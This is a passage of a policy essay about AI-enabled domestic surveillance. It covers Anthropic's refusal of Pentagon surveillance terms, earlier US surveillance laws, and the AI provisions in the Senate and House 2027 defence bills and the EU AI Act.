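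Some suppliers are not Chinese. In June, Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a commercial intelligence firm with Israeli and Singaporean links. Besides the ICE programmes, US officials reportedly used AI in 2025 to review the social media accounts of foreign students whose visas they might revoke.

### Can one country hold back alone?

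Scharre and Lamberth describe a long case of restraint by one country. Japan sent tens of thousands of soldiers with guns into Korea in 1592, but almost gave guns up for about 250 years under the Tokugawa rulers, who took power in 1603. The government moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether or not they made anything, and approved hardly any orders except its own. In 1853 an American squadron with 64-pound guns sailed into Tokyo Bay, where the defenders had two-hundred-year-old cannons that fired shot of eight pounds or less.

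Japan's restraint ended because foreigners had better weapons. A country that chooses not to monitor its own population does not become easier to invade in the same way. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and more than 150,000 informants to watch 16 million citizens. West Germany built nothing on that scale at home, and East Germany gained no military advantage from the difference. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, a domestic norm needs the agreement of only one state, which should make it easier to keep than a ban on poison gas.

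Officials who favour broader surveillance dispute this. They argue that foreign spies and terrorists hide among the population, so an agency that cannot search domestic data will miss some of them. They can also point to foreign surveillance. According to Anthropic, the Chinese bureau with the manual asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Canada's restraint towards its own citizens does not protect those marchers, and a Canadian agency could reasonably say that it needs to know more about who is watching them. Such cases give even a government that dislikes what China does a reason to collect more at home.

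Allies can also get around a norm that protects only a country's own citizens by monitoring each other's populations and sharing the results. In February 2015 Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that British agencies had received data from American mass surveillance programmes unlawfully until December 2014, when the government disclosed the rules for doing so. The tribunal objected to the secrecy of the rules and let the sharing continue.

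Anthropic's position has a similar gap. Its policy for ordinary customers forbids surveillance of people without their consent, which is why it banned the Malian consultant. But its limit in the Pentagon's contract protected only Americans, so it might have let the American military run the same platform on Mali's phone networks. Amodei can answer that voters in a democracy hold their government to account for its foreign intelligence. But people in Mali do not vote in American elections, and if Americans condemn a Malian government's platform, that government can reply that they have ruled out such a system only for use on themselves.

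## Should a company or a legislature draw the line?

Anthropic decided that its limit would protect Americans but not Malians, and no voter, legislator or judge had a say. The Pentagon's main objection to the refusal is that Anthropic set the entire limit this way.

### The case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's standard in a January speech at SpaceX, before the dispute became public. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes him as saying he would judge AI models by whether they were accurate and useful, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The argument depends on the word "lawful". Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove a president who misuses his powers, but they cannot remove Dario Amodei. If his company can forbid what Congress allows, it has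 taken a decision away from people who answer to the public. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned in a similar way when it left the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

The principle behind Anthropic's refusal also covers refusals that its admirers may dislike. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with sea drones. Musk declined, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in an act of war. He may have judged the risk correctly, but one businessman was deciding how a country under invasion could defend itself. If conscience entitles Amodei to refuse surveillance work, it also entitles Musk to refuse Ukraine's request, and it entitles some future supplier to refuse to help investigate extremists whose politics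 its owner shares.

The objection also gets stronger as a refusal spreads. When one developer refuses, the Pentagon buys from another and the elected government loses little. If every capable developer refused, a few executives would in effect have repealed a lawful power. People who want Anthropic's refusal to become a norm therefore have more to justify than people who only defend its right to refuse.

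Defenders of the refusal reply that a seller who declines a job has not taken over the buyer's decision. Judge Lin and the government's supporters agreed that the Pentagon may buy from another company and that a company may turn down the Pentagon's business. The Defense Production Act also gives the government a way to override an unwilling supplier. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not. It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to remove limits from a model. But an official who tried would have to defend the order in court under a law that Congress wrote, which is more accountable than announcing a punishment on social media.

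Amodei replies that the law has not caught up with AI. This is persuasive to the extent that "lawful" covers practices Congress never dealt with as well as those it considered and allowed. Buying Americans' records in bulk mostly falls in the first group. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to require warrants for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. A critic can say that Congress had its chance, but it is hard to find in that record a democratic decision either to allow the purchases or to appoint Anthropic to stop them.

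Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. The company let the military use Claude for targeting and for surveillance abroad, so someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong in itself will find the limit arbitrary. Still others distrust Anthropic's motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it, and the refusal brought it new customers. Motive matters less for whether the limit is right than for how long Anthropic will keep it. A company that profits from its principles has an extra reason to keep them, but only while the profit lasts.

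Both sides say the public supports them, and both can cite a poll. In June 2013, just after Snowden's first disclosures, a poll by the Pew Research Center and the Washington Post described the NSA as using secret court orders to track millions of Americans' calls to investigate terrorism, and 56 percent found this acceptable. The same week, CBS News asked about the government collecting the phone records of "ordinary Americans", and 58 percent disapproved. Pew then ran an experiment with eight descriptions of the surveillance. Support was about 12 points higher when the question mentioned court approval and about 9 points higher when it mentioned terrorism. It ranged from 16 percent, for collecting the content of calls and emails when the question mentioned neither, to 41 percent, for collecting only dates, times and numbers when it mentioned both.

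Pew's experiment suggests that a question about "any lawful use" would draw more support than one about an AI model writing a file on a school secretary, although both could describe the same act. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 80 percent said agencies should need a warrant to buy sensitive data, but that question named the purchase. No wording in Pew's experiment won majority support for the surveillance, which is some evidence that the public leans towards a limit but weak evidence that voters would punish a government for ignoring one.

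### What Congress did after earlier exposures

American legislators have twice turned anger about surveillance into law. In neither case did a company's refusal set them off.

In August 1945, as wartime censorship ended, the US Army asked the three companies that carried most international telegrams to go on handing over copies, in what became Project SHAMROCK. The companies' lawyers doubted that it was legal, and one company, ITT, refused. According to Army records that Senate investigators later found, officers told ITT that Western Union had agreed and suggested that ITT would not want to be the only company that did not cooperate. ITT gave in. In Granovetter's terms, the Army had identified the firm with the lowest threshold for complying and used its agreement to persuade the next. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured the companies that President Truman's administration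 would protect them from prosecution.

SHAMROCK ran for almost thirty years. By the 1970s NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 telegrams a month to read. The agency also kept a watch list of Americans whose messages it wanted. The list included Martin Luther King Jr. and, as documents released in 2013 showed, Senator Frank Church.

Church led the Senate committee that exposed the project in 1975. Three years later Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the Senate approved by 95 votes to 1. An agency that wanted to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes now had to persuade a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. Before then, presidents of both parties had claimed the power to order such wiretaps on their own authority.

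The 1978 Act regulated wiretaps and left most other methods alone. The NSA could still collect messages abroad without a court order, including messages to and from Americans, as long as it was not targeting a particular American. The Act did not cover the purchase of records, which hardly had a market then. The 9/11 Commission later found that confusion about the rules that developed around the Act had kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing what they knew about the hijackers. After the attacks, President Bush authorised wiretaps outside the Act. The New York Times revealed them in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress made much of the practice legal by adding Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual warrant.

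Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 led to the second law, the USA Freedom Act of 2 June 2015. Congress acted partly because the provision that the NSA had relied on to collect phone records was due to expire, as it did the day before the act passed. A federal appeals court had also just ruled that the provision had never authorised bulk collection. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to a specific target, the target's contacts and those people's contacts. Even so, the agency received more than 150 million call records in 2016 from orders covering about 40 targets. In 2018 it found that it had received records it had no right to and deleted three years' worth of records. It then shut the programme down.

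Like the 1978 Act, the 2015 law addressed the method newspapers had reported. It restricted what the government could demand from companies in bulk, but not what it could buy, collect overseas or gather under Section 702, so someone could still have compiled the Phoenix secretary's file after it passed.

These laws also leave companies less room to refuse. In 2007 Yahoo declined to hand over users' messages under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and it objected in the secret court that hears such cases. Yahoo lost, the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, and the company complied. The public learned most of this in 2014. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can point to Yahoo as the proper model: a company that thinks an order is unlawful should argue its case before a judge and then obey. Anthropic's situation was different because the Pentagon wanted a contract, and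 nobody had ordered the company to do anything.

### Slotkin's clause

Congress began to consider military AI surveillance within weeks of Anthropic's refusal. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups inside the country without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", and the ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used". The bill would also forbid using AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and worship.

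The clause goes well beyond existing law. The Pentagon could not get around it by buying data from a broker, because the origin of the data does not matter. An officer could not run a whole city's records through a model to look for suspicious people, because the legal basis has to be individual. The secretary would have no file unless somebody could first give a reason to look at her. American courts use "articulable" to describe the facts an officer needs to stop someone in the street, which is a lower standard than a warrant requires. The clause is also wider than Anthropic's limit, because it protects anyone in the United States, including foreigners, and does not depend on the word "mass". The bill lets the defence secretary waive its rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but provides no waiver for surveillance.

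It has gaps as well. It would bind the Pentagon, including the NSA, but not the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which have more to do with people like the secretary. It restricts only AI, so analysts could still build the same file by hand. A Pentagon lawyer could also object that it is too broad. Read literally, it might stop software from monitoring a base's fence cameras, since that means watching people without a reason to suspect any one of them.

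Senator Slotkin's office, in its summary *AI Guardrails Act*, said the surveillance ban "reinforces these existing protections" in the Constitution and the intelligence laws. This was probably good politics, because it let Republicans support the clause without admitting that current practice needed to change. But it made the ban sound weaker than its text, and it let anyone who wanted a weaker version argue that nothing would be lost.

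Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, took another approach in *S. 4656* (2026), which she introduced on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's draft text (2026) lists "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" as a high-consequence use, along with nuclear command and lethal targeting. According to NOTUS, senior officials would have to approve such uses first and notify Congress. That notice would help with the secrecy problem, which Slotkin's bill does not address.

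### What the Senate committee did with it

A bill sponsored by a single senator rarely passes on its own. The usual route is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the Act one of the few bills Congress treats as compulsory, and note that earlier versions shut the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE out of government networks.

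In early June Slotkin told NOTUS she expected her bill to go into the base text of the 2027 defence bill, the version committee members start from. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said. The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved the defence bill 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Slotkin voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran, but her office listed the AI Guardrails Act among the provisions she had won and announced that AI could not be used to spy on Americans. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also described the bill as a ban on monitoring people in the United States.

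The text is much weaker than that. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee mostly used a later bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The result is section 1647, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It keeps Slotkin's four verbs and her phrase about the origin of the data. It drops the individual legal basis and the sentence on protected activities, and it adds three escapes:

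- The ban gives way to anything "provided in another statute".
- It covers collecting or analysing information about people only where the Constitution does not already permit it.
- It does not apply to "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

A rule against illegal surveillance adds little to the law, and the last exception is close to the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused to sign. The best argument that the rule still has some force depends on the phrase "applicable provisions". If a court took this to mean that some law must authorise the surveillance, buying the secretary's records would require a law that allows it, not just the absence of a law against it. The Pentagon would probably answer that its general authority to gather intelligence allows the purchase.

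It is also unclear whether the ban covers intelligence software. Near its end, the section limits its "requirements" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which would leave out a model that sorts phone records for an analyst. However, an earlier list exempts non-weapon systems from the section's rules on human judgment and testing but not from its list of banned uses, so the drafters may have meant the surveillance ban to apply more widely. Judges also dislike readings that leave a clause without effect. A drafter could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether the ban covers such software.

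The section ends with a statement that it is meant to be temporary, until the technology matures, and gives no date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider an expiry date of a year or two for detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so that legislators have to revisit them. For surveillance, the effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If Congress had done nothing in 2015, a surveillance power that was about to lapse would have ended, but the same inaction would remove a limit on surveillance if the limit were the thing expiring.

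Other parts of the bill would help the Pentagon replace a supplier that refuses. One would require it to offer more models on GenAI.mil, and another would make large AI contractors report on their security. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill with the same aim, which would require companies to report stolen models within 72 hours and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. Under these sensible rules, the Pentagon would learn about its suppliers, but Congress would learn nothing about what the Pentagon does with the models.

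### The House text and the bill in December

The House committee approved its own bill 44 to 12. Liang calls it sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and AI, and lists what the new policy must cover, mainly who is responsible for the use of force. Neither Liang nor Basumallik and colleagues describe any ban on surveillance in it.

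The Senate bill then stalled. A vote on 14 July to begin debating it failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). That month, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to put robust limits into the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

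In early December 2026 Congress had not finished the bill, so the fate of the surveillance clause was still undecided. The two chambers negotiate the final text in private. The House negotiators have no matching provision to trade, which makes the clause easy to drop, but it would require so little of the Pentagon that they may leave it in.

### Other American routes

The 2027 intelligence bill touches on domestic surveillance but not on AI. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, one section limits the domestic activities of a single office, the National Counterterrorism Center. The center could apparently hold intelligence on domestic terrorism only to support its work on international terrorism, which is a useful limit.

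The argument over Section 702 matters more, because it concerns Americans' messages collected by programmes aimed at foreigners. The FBI has been able to search these messages for an American's name without a warrant. In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. Officials argued that the searches help them warn people whom foreign spies or hackers have targeted, and that a warrant would often be impossible to get in time. Supporters of the amendment answered that the government should not use a search to read messages it could not have collected directly. The renewal that year lasted only until April 2026, so Congress had to take up the question again in the same spring as the Anthropic dispute. A warrant rule would restrict searches for a named person but would do less to restrict a model that reads the whole collection and suggests names, unless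 the rule was written to cover that use.

States can act sooner than Congress, but they cannot restrict the Pentagon. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its police and agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Federal agencies could still buy Montanans' data, because a state cannot regulate how the federal government does its work.

### The European bans

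The European Union has gone furthest in banning AI surveillance by name. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has forbidden anyone to build face recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its product. The act also forbids systems that infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from a person's face or body, and it forbids police to identify people by their faces in public in real time. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

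The ban on live face recognition has three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes that appear on a fixed list. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, or within 24 hours in an emergency, and their country must have passed a law allowing it. Looser rules apply to running recorded footage through the same software. Critics think the exceptions give police a reason to install the cameras everywhere, and a network built for the exceptions can also be used for other purposes. Supporters can argue that a government would never have accepted a rule that stopped it from using the technology to look for a kidnapped child.

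The EU's AI Act does not apply to intelligence agencies. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each country. A European version of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would fall outside the Act.

European judges have filled part of this gap. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not order phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records, even for national security, except for a limited time when the country faces a serious and present threat. The ruling does not cover agencies that intercept communications themselves. It still comes closer than the AI Act to the limit Anthropic wanted, and several governments have resisted it ever since.

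| Text | Whom it binds | Would it stop an AI profile built from bought records? | How far beyond earlier law? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Agencies wiretapping inside the US | No | Far, for wiretaps | In force, loosened in 2008 |
| USA Freedom Act, 2015 | Agencies demanding records from companies | No | Ended one bulk programme | NSA closed the replacement programme |
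| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | The Pentagon, including the NSA | Yes, without an individual legal basis | Far | Not law |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | The Pentagon, perhaps only for lethal systems | Probably not | Barely | Not settled |
| House defence bill | The Pentagon | No known surveillance clause | Not at all on surveillance, as far as is known | Not settled |
| Montana's data law, 2025 | Montana's own agencies | Yes, for the data it covers | Far, within the state | In force |
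| EU AI Act bans | Police, companies and others, but not national security | Only if the profile uses banned biometric methods | Far for police, not at all for intelligence agencies | In force since February 2025 |

A weak clause in the American defence bill could leave later refusers worse off than no clause. The Pentagon could tell a supplier that Congress has considered AI surveillance and drawn the line at existing law, which would weaken Amodei's argument that legislators have not caught up. But the gas clause in the Washington treaty of 1922 also seemed only to repeat existing law, and it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Slotkin's phrase about the origin of the data is the part of section 1647 most likely to become a basis for later law in the same way, if it is still there when the bill passes.
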